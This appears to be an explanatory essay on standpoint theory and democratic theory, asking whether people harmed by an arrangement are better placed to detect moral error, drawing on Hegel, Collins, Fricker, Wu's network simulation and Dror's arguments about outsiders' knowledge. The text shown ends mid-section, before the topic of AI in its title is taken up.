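# Affected people as detectors of moral error, and whether AI can speak for them

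## What is meant by saying that those harmed are best placed to notice a wrong?

Societies sometimes permit or even approve of practices that they later regard as wrong. According to two bodies of thought, the people who suffer from such a practice are often well placed to see that something is wrong. One is standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and social scientists developed from the 1970s onward to explain how a person's place in society affects what they know. The other is a strand of democratic theory about what ordinary citizens can tell a government that its experts cannot. Both involve a claim about knowledge, which is separate from any claim that harmed people deserve sympathy or a vote.

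To say that those harmed are best placed to notice a wrong is to say that they tend to be more reliable reporters of it than other people. The philosopher Emily Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, observes that a woman in a university philosophy department will probably give a more accurate answer than a man about whether the department is sexist. Similarly, a white member may report that the department is free of racial prejudice while a colleague of colour reports otherwise. The woman may be wrong and the man right, but an inquirer who could ask only one of them would do better to ask her. She is asked only whether the department is sexist, not where the sexism comes from or which hiring rule would cure it.

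### Four claims about knowledge and social position

Tilton sorts standpoint theorists' views into four claims and notes that not everyone in the field accepts all four.

The situated knowledge thesis holds that what people know depends partly on their social position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot. One person walks up to a building and sees an entrance, while another, who uses a wheelchair, sees a long flight of stairs and no ramp. The thesis treats everyone's knowledge as partial, including that of the powerful, and does not rank the two visitors.

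The claim that some people are better placed than others comes with the advantage thesis, which holds that marginalized people tend to know more than others about how their own marginalization works. (A marginalized group is one with less power and credibility than others in its society.) Many authors call this the inversion thesis, and *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) shows why the name fits. People whom others dismiss as uneducated or unreliable may know things that the privileged do not know, or have a stake in not knowing, which reverses the usual order of credibility. Wylie says only that they "may" know better, "in some crucial respects". *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (Wylie, 2012) describes the difference that social position makes as contingent and specific to a problem or domain. For example, a domestic worker's position might teach her a great deal about how her employers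 treat people without teaching her anything about the tax code.

According to the achievement thesis, being marginalized does not by itself give people understanding. They reach a standpoint through reflection and shared effort, and many never do.

The remaining claim, which is about method, is that at least some inquiry should begin from marginalized lives. The philosopher of science Sandra Harding held that those lives give researchers questions to ask. For example, many women did a day's paid work and then a second day's work at home, which gave researchers a reason to ask whether this arrangement was due to nature or culture. Harding, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this, expected research that began from marginalized lives to give a less distorted picture of men's lives as well as women's.

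### Perspective and standpoint

Standpoint theorists use "perspective" for what ordinary English might call a standpoint, the outlook a person has simply from occupying a social position. They use "standpoint" for a critical understanding of how a social order works, built from the experience of those whom that order disadvantages. Harding said that anyone can have a perspective by "opening one's eyes", whereas a standpoint takes a struggle. The usual model is the consciousness-raising group of the women's movement, in which women compared experiences that each had taken for a private difficulty and worked out together what the experiences had in common.

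Wylie argues that no viable standpoint theory can assume that oppression automatically makes a person know better. Critics often accuse standpoint theorists of believing this, but Wylie doubts that any of them ever did. Tilton adds that the assumption leaves the connection between oppression and knowledge unexplained and cannot account for marginalized people who sincerely accept the ideology that oppresses them. This last point seems decisive. Two women can share a woman's position and experience yet disagree about whether husbands ought to rule their wives. They cannot both be right, so their position alone cannot make either of them right.

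*Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Briana Toole to show how much a person can know from her perspective without having a standpoint. Elsabeth and Janie attend a college in a tall building. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair and has to wait for the elevator. Her floor has no buttons for opening the doors, so she often has to wait there too until somebody comes along. When the college runs a survey on accessibility, Elsabeth answers that the building is not accessible and lists steps the college could take. Janie writes that things seem fine to her. Elsabeth knows more than Janie about the building's accessibility, yet Milanovich is inclined to say that she does not have a standpoint. She learned what she knows by moving through the building, and nothing in the story suggests that she has examined how it came to be inaccessible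 or why others fail to notice.

Elsabeth's complaint was correct and useful to the college before she had any theory, but a standpoint would add a good deal. She might come to see the doors as one instance of a problem that also includes kerbs and public transport. She might trace a feeling of shame about her body to other people's ideals, or discover that her need for a safe bathroom overlaps with that of transgender students. Milanovich therefore calls what a position gives "advantage" and what a standpoint gives "privilege". Not all writers make this distinction, and much of the quarrel over standpoint theory comes from confusing the two.

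### From Hegel to Harding

The idea has a long history. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), Hegel describes two minds that fight for recognition until one becomes master and the other bondsman. The master is disappointed by his victory because the only recognition he now receives is from someone he regards as a dependent. The bondsman, meanwhile, works. He sees his own thought take lasting form in the things he shapes, and so discovers that he has "a mind of his own". Hegel holds that this discovery requires fear and service as well as labour. Later readers concluded from the story that one understands oppression better from the slave's position than from the master's. This goes beyond the text, in which the bondsman becomes aware of himself but doesn't develop a theory of slavery.

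Karl Marx applied the contrast to property owners and workers, arguing that both live in the same condition of alienation, but the owners feel at home in it while the workers feel that it destroys them. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács quotes this passage and builds on it in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He writes that social reality as it first appears is "the same" for both classes, but each comes to understand it through different concepts, which depend on the class's place in the economy. He concluded that when the workers understand themselves, they also objectively understand the society that produced them. But he did not equate this understanding with the aims that individual workers, or even the whole class, happen to have at a given time. His account is an early outline of the achievement thesis. It also carries a danger, because a theorist who separates what workers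 think from what their position would teach them can overrule any actual worker.

Feminist writers adopted this framework in the 1970s and 1980s. The sociologist Dorothy Smith argued in 1974 that her discipline drew its concepts from men's lives and missed what women knew, for example about family relations. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock replaced Marx's division between classes with the division of labour between the sexes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits her 1983 chapter with introducing standpoint epistemology, and describes the advantage as belonging especially to marginalized people who engage in political activism. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about Black women who worked inside white households or universities without fully belonging to them. Harding turned the approach into a general argument about scientific objectivity. According to Toole's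 *Demarginalizing Standpoint Epistemology* (2020), the theory began as a gendered counterpart to Marx's and later expanded to include race and sexuality.

The danger in Lukács's position has come up again in a recent dispute. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2024 that standpoint theorists should give up the achievement thesis. According to Milanovich, Bright suspects that achieving a standpoint in practice means agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Educated people would then get to decide what the marginalized believe without finding out. Bright proposes instead that a group's standpoint on a question is the view that would win a hypothetical majority vote among its affected members.

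Bright also appeals to the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. When a whole group has absorbed an ideology, its members can be wrong more often than right, and their mistakes are no longer independent. Milanovich similarly objects that marginalized people can be misinformed and can feel contempt for themselves and for other groups, and that counting beliefs does not show how people came to hold them.

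Bright seems right to worry that ignoring complaints from people without the approved analysis loses information, but Milanovich seems to have the better case about understanding where a harm comes from.

### The wearer and the shoemaker

The democratic version of the claim is simpler. The American philosopher John Dewey made it in 1926, in lectures that became *The Public and Its Problems*. He was responding to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who had argued that policy was too far from ordinary citizens' lives for their opinions to guide it. Dewey conceded a good deal to experts, but wrote that the wearer of a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if a skilled shoemaker may be the best judge of how to fix it. The remark is part of a larger account of what voting and public discussion are for.

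Dewey's shoe wearer can be anyone, not only a member of a marginalized group. The broader term is affected people, meaning those who bear the effects of an arrangement, whether or not they form a recognised social group. People who work at night are a good example, and Milanovich uses them to show that a social position need not match any demographic category. They have different employers and live in different cities, but they all sleep during the day and find few coffee shops open at midnight, whether in Seattle or Kansas City.

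Dewey's remark about the shoe is easy to read too broadly, because it touches on several kinds of knowledge. Dealing with a wrong requires noticing it, explaining it, and finding a remedy. Explaining it means finding what causes the harm and saying why it is a wrong and not merely a burden. Dewey holds that the wearer is better placed to notice the trouble and where it lies, and allows that the shoemaker may be the better judge of the remedy. He does not say in the remark who is better placed to explain the wrong.

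People can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who knows that the dishwasher is broken but doesn't understand it well enough to fix it. Wylie reports that the philosopher Uma Narayan made the same distinction within standpoint theory. Narayan held that oppressed people know daily life under oppression better than anyone else does, but do not necessarily know its causes better. They are often shut out of education, and so from the history and concepts they would need to explain their oppression. Wylie's example is the assembly plants on the Mexican side of the United States border. Workers there know intimately how managers use work discipline to extract profit, but they may have no way of learning why investors moved the factory from West Virginia, or whether they will move it to Indonesia next.

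Affected people's ability to propose remedies is more mixed than the shoe remark suggests. Elsabeth proposed specific steps, and a college would be foolish to ignore them. But a student who cannot walk might not think of putting Braille on the elevator buttons, and she does not have to find the money. So the advantage affected people have in noticing a wrong does not establish that they are also best at explaining or repairing it. Each of those claims needs its own argument. Standpoint theorists offer one for explanation, which depends on affected people doing the work that the achievement thesis demands.

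### Moral error and error signals

From here on, "moral error" means a wrong that a society permits or approves of. People can use the term whether they think such a society has missed a moral fact or failed by standards it would accept on reflection. Violence within marriage is an example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how campaigns by women and their male allies helped change opinion and law, so that in at least some parts of the world people no longer treat such violence as a normal part of marriage.

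An error signal is information that shows a decision-maker that a policy or value may be mistaken. It can be a false alarm. For example, a factory owner who has to pay for safer machinery will complain about the cost without having been wronged. Error signals can come from accident statistics or an outside investigator, but the ones discussed here come from objections. An objection is any act by which affected people signal that something is wrong, such as complaining, voting, protesting or refusing to go along.

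The definition mentions policies and values separately because they fail in different ways. Elsabeth's college presumably agrees that students should be able to reach their classrooms, and has only failed to make that possible. In her survey answer, she reports this failure in terms the college already accepts. Dewey's image suits this kind of case, since wearer and shoemaker agree that shoes should not pinch. It suits a mistaken value less well, because then the shoemaker believes that the shoe ought to pinch that particular foot, and the wearer, who has heard this since childhood, may believe it too. She still feels the pain, but to recognise it as a wrong she may need the kind of shared work that turns a perspective into a standpoint.

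## Why might people harmed by an arrangement see what others miss?

The claim that harmed people are better reporters of a wrong needs an explanation of how being harmed leads to knowledge of the wrong. Philosophers and sociologists have proposed several explanations, most of which could be true together. But they apply to different people, and few cover both noticing a wrong and explaining it.

### Evidence from daily life

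The simplest explanation is that affected people run into the evidence more often. By the end of a term, Elsabeth will have waited for the elevator at many hours of the day, while Janie will have had no reason to think about it. Elsabeth need not be more observant than Janie or care more about justice. Even some critics of standpoint theory accept this much. Walter and Mossner (2026) report in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* that the philosopher Lidal Dror attributes whatever advantage oppressed people have to their evidence and motivation, and thinks others could in principle acquire both.

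People often can't tell from daily life alone how their treatment compares with that of others. A Black driver whom the police stop five times in a year knows a great deal about those stops. To find out whether the police treat white drivers differently, he also has to know how often they stop white drivers and how they speak to them, which he rarely sees. Statistics can supply such comparisons. Kinney and Bright (2021), in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, cite a study of nearly the whole United States population between 1989 and 2015. Among men born into the poorest families, 21 per cent of Black men were behind bars on a given day, compared with 6 per cent of white men. Among men born into the richest 1 per cent of families, the figures were 2.2 and 0.2 per cent.

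No individual could have observed that, so Dror thinks social scientists and historians are best placed to understand how marginalization works. This seems right about the extent of a harm. But researchers need a reason to count one thing rather than another, and drivers' complaints are an obvious source of those reasons.

### Reasons to find out, and reasons not to

Much of the evidence is public, so access to it cannot be the whole explanation. In a 2016 Pew Research Center poll, 88 per cent of Black Americans said that the police treat Black people less fairly than white people, but only 50 per cent of white Americans agreed. People harmed by a bias have an obvious reason to investigate it, while people who benefit may have reasons to avoid the subject, including guilt. Kinney and Bright accept that guilt plays a part, but they argue that a privileged person could rationally avoid the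 information even if learning it took no money or effort and caused no distress.

This is surprising, because in 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who always choose the option with the best average outcome never have a reason to refuse free information. Kinney and Bright illustrate his result with John, a white man who needs to take a train that costs $50. He could travel free on his roommate's pass, but he would pay a $250 fine if a conductor looked at it closely. John thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that conductors favour white passengers. His chance of a close inspection is 10 per cent if they do and 50 per cent if they don't. Overall he faces a 42 per cent chance of the fine, an average loss of $105, so he buys a ticket.

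Now suppose John can find out whether conductors are biased. If they are, using the pass will cost him only $25 on average, so he will use it. If they are not, he will buy a ticket as before. His average cost falls from $50 to $45, which makes the information worth $5 to him.

Kinney and Bright then make John cautious. They use the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice, which allows a person to give extra weight to bad outcomes. John starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by the square of his chance of doing at least that well. If he asks about the conductors, he has a 2 per cent chance of ending up with the fine, an 80 per cent chance of buying a ticket and an 18 per cent chance of riding free. The value of asking is therefore:

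−250 + (0.98² × 200) + (0.18² × 50) = −56.30

Buying a ticket without asking costs him $50 for certain, so he would pay up to $6.30 not to find out. He is afraid he would learn that conductors favour people like him, rely on it, and then meet the one conductor who checks.

Kelly, a person of colour, has the same attitude to money and risk. Conductors inspect Kelly's pass often enough that buying a ticket is the better choice whether or not they favour white passengers. Learning whether they do would not lead Kelly to risk riding without a ticket, so Kelly has no reason to avoid finding out. But Kelly also has no reason to make an effort to find out, because the answer would not change what Kelly does. The example therefore explains why privileged people look away better than it explains why harmed people look. To have a reason to look, harmed people need some use for what they learn, such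 as an appeal they could file or a union they could join.

Kinney and Bright offer this only as a possible explanation of elite ignorance. It requires privileged people to overestimate their own risks and to be unsure whether they are privileged. It would not work for apartheid South Africa, where the law specified who had which advantages. Yong (2024), in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, replies that, even on Buchak's theory, whether people avoid information depends on how relevant they expect it to be, what they already believe about their options and how they feel about risk. John's choice does depend on the numbers in the example. If biased conductors inspected white passengers' passes only 1 per cent of the time instead of 10, an equally cautious John would pay about $1.16 to learn the truth.

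### Watching the powerful

Some affected people also learn a great deal about those who have power over them. In 1940, almost 60 per cent of employed African American women were domestic workers. In *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), Patricia Hill Collins described what these women learned while cooking, cleaning and raising children in white households. They saw their employers in private, and many concluded that their employers owed their superior position largely to racism and not to greater intelligence or talent. Collins called these women "outsiders within" because they worked inside white families but knew they would never belong to them.

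Collins drew on an essay by the sociologist Georg Simmel about the "stranger", who is close enough to a group to observe it and distant enough to notice patterns that its members are too immersed to see. People also confide in strangers. One of Collins's examples comes from the researcher Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic for six months as part of a study. One day, while Rollins was having lunch in the kitchen, her employers held a conversation as if she weren't there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they gave no sign of noticing. She found being ignored one of the worst affronts to her dignity, but it also let her record what they said.

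This advantage depends on contact, so not everyone harmed by an arrangement has it. Collins observes that domestic workers saw sides of white elites that the workers' own husbands did not. The assembly workers on the Mexican border have no such view of the investors who decide where the factory goes, because they never meet them. Collins also says that Black women themselves may not see the outlines of their standpoint clearly, and she gives Black women intellectuals the job of clarifying it. Bright's worry about educated people deciding what a group really thinks applies here too, although Collins denies that there is a single platform for judging whether a thinker is correct.

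### A model in which one group does not listen

An outsider within has to watch the powerful, who can mostly ignore her. The philosopher Charles Mills wrote that Black people often had to become "lay anthropologists" of white society to survive. In *Those Who Know Better*, Wu (2023) uses a computer simulation to test whether this imbalance alone could leave the ignored group better informed.

Wu's model can be applied to a group of doctors comparing two drugs. The doctors know that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new, but suppose they know that it works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. The true rate is 60, which they have to discover. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give B to a fixed number of patients, and the others give A. They share their results and revise their beliefs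 by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

For example, a doctor whose belief is 0.7 tries B once, and it works. The new belief is:

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78

A failure would have lowered it to 0.61, and three failures in a row would have lowered it to 0.41, at which point the doctor would go back to A. Using A gives no information about B, so if every doctor gives up on B after a run of bad luck, they get no new evidence about it and all stay wrong.

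Wu divided the doctors into two groups that differ only in whose results they learn from. Marginalized doctors learn from everyone's results, while dominant doctors learn only from their own group's. Wu tried communities of 3, 6, 12 and 18 doctors, with the marginalized group making up between one-sixth and two-thirds. She varied B's success rate from 51 to 80 per cent and the number of trials per round from 1 to 20. She ran each combination 10,000 times and compared it with a community in which everyone learns from everyone.

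A run can end in three ways: everyone becomes almost certain that B is better, everyone abandons B, or the groups split, with only the marginalized doctors correctly believing that B is better. The opposite split cannot last, because dominant doctors who believed in B would keep testing it, and the marginalized doctors would hear the results.

The marginalized group reached the truth more often than the dominant group in every combination. It also got there faster and chose the better drug more often along the way. Some of this follows from the set-up, since marginalized doctors receive more information and only they can be right when the groups split. Less obviously, marginalized doctors also reached the truth more often than doctors in the community where everyone listens, even though both receive the same number of reports. This held except when the problem was so easy that the community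 solved it within about three rounds.

This happens because the first trials of B can go badly by chance. If all the doctors listen to one another, they all hear about every failure and may all drop B at once. Dominant doctors who ignore the marginalized group hear about fewer failures, so some of them are likely to keep using B for longer. Marginalized doctors who have already given up on B still see those later results and can change their minds, so they benefit from the dominant group's slowness to react. The dominant group does worse than it would have done by listening, because it learns from fewer results. The community as a whole reaches the truth less often and more slowly.

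Wu tested whether extra information fully explained the marginalized group's advantage by giving agents fewer links to the other group than to their own. With 18 agents, one-third of them marginalized, she could set the links so that members of both groups learned from the same number of people on average. The marginalized group still reached the truth more often, but generally took longer. In another variation, the dominant group discounted the other group's reports without ignoring them completely. The two groups then always ended up with the same belief, and the marginalized group's only advantages were that it learned faster and made better choices along the way.

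The advantage therefore depends on who listens to whom. If dominant doctors kept their results to themselves and still used everyone else's, they would have the advantage. Commenting on Wu's *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman points out that a group shut out of education may have no access to the dominant group's evidence, in which case the model gives no reason to expect an advantage. The model also doesn't require anyone to be harmed. Wu notes that company scientists who read academic papers but keep their own findings secret are in the same position as her marginalized doctors. Her result supports the conclusion that being ignored doesn't necessarily make a group ignorant, but it doesn't explain why people would notice their own mistreatment.

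Wu's doctors also face a factual question with one right answer, and they agree about what counts as success. When a society approves of a wrong, people may agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

### Finding a name

The history of the term "sexual harassment" shows how people can begin to settle such a disagreement. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells it from two earlier histories. In 1966, Carmita Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University. Five years later she became the first woman to be an administrative assistant there. The promotion brought her into regular contact with a professor who brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and made sexual gestures in front of her. The stress gave her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. After failing to get a transfer,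 she quit in 1974.

When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left her job. She could only say that her reasons were "personal". The state labour department rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's consciousness-raising group. As Wood described what the professor had done, every woman in the group recognised something that had happened to her too. They decided to hold a speak-out, a public meeting where women would describe such experiences. They needed a name for the subject to advertise the meeting, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

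The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's case her central example of hermeneutical injustice, an idea she set out in an early form in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (Fricker, 2006). People suffer this injustice when they cannot make sense of an important experience or explain it to others because their group has had too little part in forming their society's concepts. Wood could have told the official that the professor made her uncomfortable, but that would have been a poor description of what he did.

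By comparing experiences, the women learned that they shared the problem. The name "sexual harassment" then let them treat a touch, a gesture and a remark as the same kind of wrong, and tell strangers about it. Maitra (2018), in *New Words for Old Wrongs*, argues that such labels work by presenting an experience as a new instance of something people already know how to judge. She adds that this can distort the experience, and "sexual harassment" is one of her two examples.

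It is less clear that Wood needed the term to notice the wrong. Fricker held that the missing concept kept her from fully understanding her own experience. Clanchy observes that several later writers find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to take her problem to a feminist group. Berenstain objects more broadly, in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, that women of colour had analysed and resisted sexual harassment at work long before the Cornell group named it, and that Fricker's account leaves them out. These critics seem right. Wood knew enough to want to escape the professor and to look for allies, but she lacked a way to convince an official that her reason for leaving was a good one. A shared concept is therefore most useful for explaining a wrong and getting others to recognise it. It also gives affected people less of a lasting advantage than daily experience does, because anyone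 can learn a word once it is in use.

### Feelings that conflict with beliefs

Wood was in distress well before anyone in Farley's group proposed a name. Walter and Mossner argue that emotions can reveal a harm that a person's beliefs would hide from her. They build on the philosopher Alison Jaggar's idea of "outlaw emotions", fitting reactions that clash with what people have learned they ought to feel. For example, a woman who receives a sexist compliment may believe she should feel flattered but feel uneasy instead. Her unease gives her a reason to question the belief. This can work even for people who grew up accepting a mistaken value, the case where Dewey's image of the pinching shoe was weakest.

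Emotions may also help people recognise new cases. Walter and Mossner imagine someone who has never experienced sexual harassment and has learned from others that groping, catcalling and standing too close all count. Then he hears a man tell a woman that she has a nice smile and should use it more often. His list does not cover this, and adding the remark will not help him judge the next case, since the same words might be harmless from a friend. Women who have often experienced such encounters may notice a silence, a forced smile or a sudden stillness. *Standpoint Know-How*, a 2026 conference abstract, compares this ability to that of a doctor who can tell that a tumour is benign but cannot say exactly how. On that view, a woman who cannot explain why a remark was harassment may still be right that it was. The abstract treats the ability as a skill that groups develop through consciousness-raising,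 so feelings alone would not be enough.

Walter and Mossner go further and claim that only people who have lived through the oppression can have some of this knowledge. Dror disagrees, partly because people can report their feelings, which then become evidence for everyone. Even if Dror is right, emotions can still help affected people notice a harm.

Emotions are less reliable as a guide to whether the harm is a wrong. Elsabeth's shame about her body, for example, made the fault seem to be hers instead of the building's. Walter and Mossner accept that feeling oppressed does not make a person oppressed. They mention white supremacists who feel excluded because others condemn their views. They answer that the condemnation is based on good reasons, whereas the expectation that women should always be cheerful is arbitrary. This distinction is sensible, but people can draw it only by arguing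 about how they ought to treat one another. The feelings alone are not enough, since the white supremacist's resentment may be just as strong as the woman's unease.

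## Can people who have not been harmed learn the same things?

Janie could spend a week beside the elevator with a notebook and learn a good deal of what Elsabeth knows. Philosophers disagree about whether an outsider who made that effort could learn everything a harmed person knows about the wrong. If harmed people only tend to know more, outsiders can catch up, and it is fair to blame them when they don't try. But if some of the knowledge requires having been harmed, no amount of effort would be enough.

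Lidal Dror thinks that outsiders could acquire the evidence and motivation of the oppressed. Dror accepts the advantage thesis, quoted in Larson's *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* (2026), that marginalized people tend to know more about their own marginalization. With one exception, Dror rejects the stronger claim that they know more because of their social position itself, and not just because of the experiences and motives that usually come with it. A white lawyer who has spent thirty years hearing complaints about the police may well know more about police racism than a Black teenager who has rarely met an officer.

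### What Jane could know

*Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) sets out Dror's main argument, which adapts the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen red. In Dror's version, Jane is a white woman and an expert on the Black civil rights movement. She knows every descriptive and moral fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States but has never lived as a Black woman facing discrimination. Dror grants that Jane doesn't know what that feels like, but finds it implausible that she therefore fails to understand how American racism operates.

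This verdict rests on Dror's view that oppression is wrong mostly because of how it treats people, for instance unequally or with less freedom than others. A law that keeps Black citizens off juries treats them unequally, including those who do not want to serve. Dror also thinks outsiders could in principle learn the relevant skills, such as spotting subtle oppression or recognising oppression in a new setting.

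Jane's case cannot settle the question alone. Dror stipulates that she knows all the moral facts, and anyone who thinks people can grasp some of those facts only through their own experience will deny that she could exist. The argument therefore depends mostly on the view about what makes oppression wrong, which is convincing for many wrongs. An auditor can discover that a firm pays women less than men for the same job without ever having had that job. But a real Jane would presumably get much of her knowledge from books, interviews and court testimony in which Black Americans described what had happened to them.

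### When the feeling is part of the wrong

Dror's exception covers claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like. One example is the claim that solitary confinement is harder to bear than a beating. Claims about humiliation or fear are often of this kind too, and many wrongs involve one or the other.

An outsider can usually know that something hurts without knowing what it feels like. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows from patients that kidney stones are agonising. People therefore seldom need to have felt a wrong themselves to recognise it, though often somebody must have felt it and told others.

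Vanello thinks this leaves something out, and returns to the case of Carmita Wood. After the professor cornered her in an elevator and kissed her, she began taking the stairs. Vanello suggests that she also suffered later, when she had to make sense of herself as someone this had happened to. On this view, the pain of having to revise one's life story is part of what makes sexual harassment wrong, and people who have been through it understand that part in a way others can't. Retellings of Wood's story don't mention this pain, but Vanello reasonably infers it.

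Holocaust survivors provide a stronger case. A historian can explain how widespread antisemitism prepared the way for the Holocaust, which a survivor may not be able to do. Yet it would be strange for a school to replace a survivor's testimony with a historian's lecture as if the two served the same purpose. Vanello attributes this difference to survivors' ability to say what it means to lead a life marked by that evil. The philosopher Avishai Margalit has pointed out that some survivors do this better than others, and Vanello does not claim that their understanding is better overall than a historian's. Listeners can come to share some of a survivor's understanding, but not all of it.

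This seems right about depth of understanding. But a student who has read only the historians already knows that the Holocaust was evil. Survivors mainly add a sense of how bad it was and in what ways. That can matter a great deal when a government admits a wrong but underrates it, perhaps by paying victims for lost wages but not for years of fear.

### Is the social position necessary?

Some standpoint theorists go much further than Vanello. As Tilton reports, Patricia Hill Collins wrote that Black women's shared experiences give them an angle of vision "unavailable to others". Nancy Hartsock held that people's material lives limit what they can understand about society, and that from some positions even a well-intentioned observer cannot see the real relations between people. The philosopher Sharon Crasnow made the point most directly, describing marginalization as necessary but not sufficient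 for knowing better. This position is attractive for a standpoint theorist because it gives oppression an essential role without implying that oppressed people automatically know better.

Tilton argues that it leads somewhere unwelcome once it is combined with another common view, that a standpoint provides important knowledge which people cannot get in any other way. She sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

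1. Only people in a marginalized social position can achieve the standpoint that goes with it.
2. Anyone who lacks that standpoint faces strong, substantive limits on what they can know.
3. Therefore, socially dominant people face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.

"Strong" here means that no effort will overcome the limits, and "substantive" means they concern important matters. Tilton cites the philosopher Kate Manne as someone who accepts such limits. In *Down Girl* (2018), Manne set out to explain how misogyny keeps all women in their place, but concentrated on straight white women who are not transgender. She explained that, because of her own privileged position, she would "inevitably (as opposed to potentially)" make a mess of writing about other women.

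Tilton rejects the first premise, and her best evidence is a comparison of two white feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published an influential book arguing that rape was a means of social control. The Black scholar and activist Angela Davis criticised her for relying on the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Tilton thinks it was no coincidence that a white author made this mistake. But the historian Gerda Lerner had attacked the same myth in 1972. Lerner called it the twin of the myth of the "bad Black woman", and said that both excused the exploitation of Black people. Lerner was white too, so being white cannot have made Brownmiller's mistake inevitable.

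A second argument comes from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus. Women's lives differ so much that no woman has experienced everything a feminist theory has to cover. If women can still theorise about the oppression of women in general, it is hard to see why men could not. This argument is weaker than the example of Lerner, since two women may have more relevant experience in common than either has with a man.

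One could instead keep the first premise and weaken the second. One way is to say that a standpoint gives people only modest kinds of knowledge, such as a city dweller's ease in darting through crowds (the philosopher Quill Kukla's example). Tilton objects that marginalized people would then know about marginalization in the same way that mechanics know about cars, and a standpoint would no longer be much of an achievement. Another way is to say that outsiders can reach the same understanding, but it counts as a "standpoint" only when a marginalized person reaches it. Tilton finds this arbitrary, but a defender might not mind, because this version already concedes that outsiders can learn what matters.

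Tilton also considers the conclusion harmful because it gives privileged people an excuse for staying ignorant and lets them appear modest while they do so. It would also leave all research on people who are marginalized in several ways to those people themselves, few of whom get academic jobs. These are good reasons to hope that the conclusion is false, but they don't show that it is, so the case against it depends heavily on Lerner's example. Lerner wrote that Black women "perceived this connection very clearly" and were early leaders in the fight against lynching. Her example therefore shows that a white historian could understand the myth, but not that she would have seen through it without them.

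### Training and allies

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, argues that marginalized standpoints are better than dominant ones, but largely agrees with Dror about who can learn from them. She begins with two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45. If they have seen the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic, each is as likely as the other to be right. If one has drunk too much wine or never looked at the bill, the other is more likely to be right. Toole argues that marginalization can likewise make people more likely to be right about their own oppression, by giving them more evidence or making them better at using it. She holds that only marginalized people can gain this advantage.

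A standpoint, however, comes from consciousness-raising, which Toole compares to professional training. A doctor and a patient may both see anxiety, a raised heart rate and a flushed face listed in the patient's file, but only the doctor infers high blood pressure. Similarly, someone who has learned about colorism, the favouring of lighter skin, may notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on more magazine covers than dark-skinned ones. People from dominant groups can get this training too, so Toole concludes that marginalization is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a standpoint. She suspects that Crasnow, who called marginalization necessary, was describing the advantages of a social position rather than a standpoint.

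The comparison with medicine is helpful but incomplete. A medical school can get some idea of whether its teaching works from whether patients get better. A consciousness-raising group has no equally clear test, and its members could train one another to make the same mistakes. Toole acknowledges that it is difficult to say who has achieved a standpoint, so her further claim that consciousness-raising is sufficient for one seems too strong.

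A recent debate applies these ideas to allies, privileged people who act to improve the position of an oppressed group. One example is Peter Norman, the white sprinter who stood with Tommie Smith and John Carlos when they gave the Black Power salute at the 1968 Olympics. Larson discusses a 2024 account by the philosophers Holly Lawford-Smith and William Tuckwell, in which allies need the group's authorisation and must show the group appropriate deference. They don't have to defer about everything, and a good ally will sometimes tell members of the group that they are mistaken.

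Larson thinks this account neglects what allies can learn. He draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that people can learn a moral truth in ways other than finding it out for themselves or taking somebody's word for it. By talking and listening, two people can put together an account of what happened to one of them, and both can gain moral knowledge. Larson argues that the listener's secondhand knowledge can have the same content as the speaker's firsthand knowledge. He also requires allies to be critically conscious, which for him means knowing that the group is oppressed. He concludes that allies can achieve standpoints, but not automatically.

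He builds much of this conclusion into his definition. A person who already recognises the oppression and talks with the people suffering it has done most of what a standpoint requires. Many self-described allies have not. The philosopher Mariana Ortega, whom Tilton discusses, described white feminists who read and cite women of colour and sincerely want to understand them, but misunderstand them without realising it. Ortega's remedy was to spend time among the people concerned, learn their language and take part in what they do.

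Few people have the time for that. Tilton replies that they needn't learn to see the world as a marginalized person does, because that would be a perspective, not a standpoint. She also thinks standpoints come in degrees, so someone who does a little of the work will tend to understand more than someone who does none. But she agrees with Ortega that conversation, unlike reading, lets people check their picture of others with the people it describes.

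### Imagining and asking

Someone who has not spoken to people in another position can try to understand them by imagining being in their place. Many people expect this to work. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley gave each of 336 online participants a description of one of eight tests of understanding other people. About 68 per cent predicted that people would do better on the test if they imagined themselves in the other person's place.

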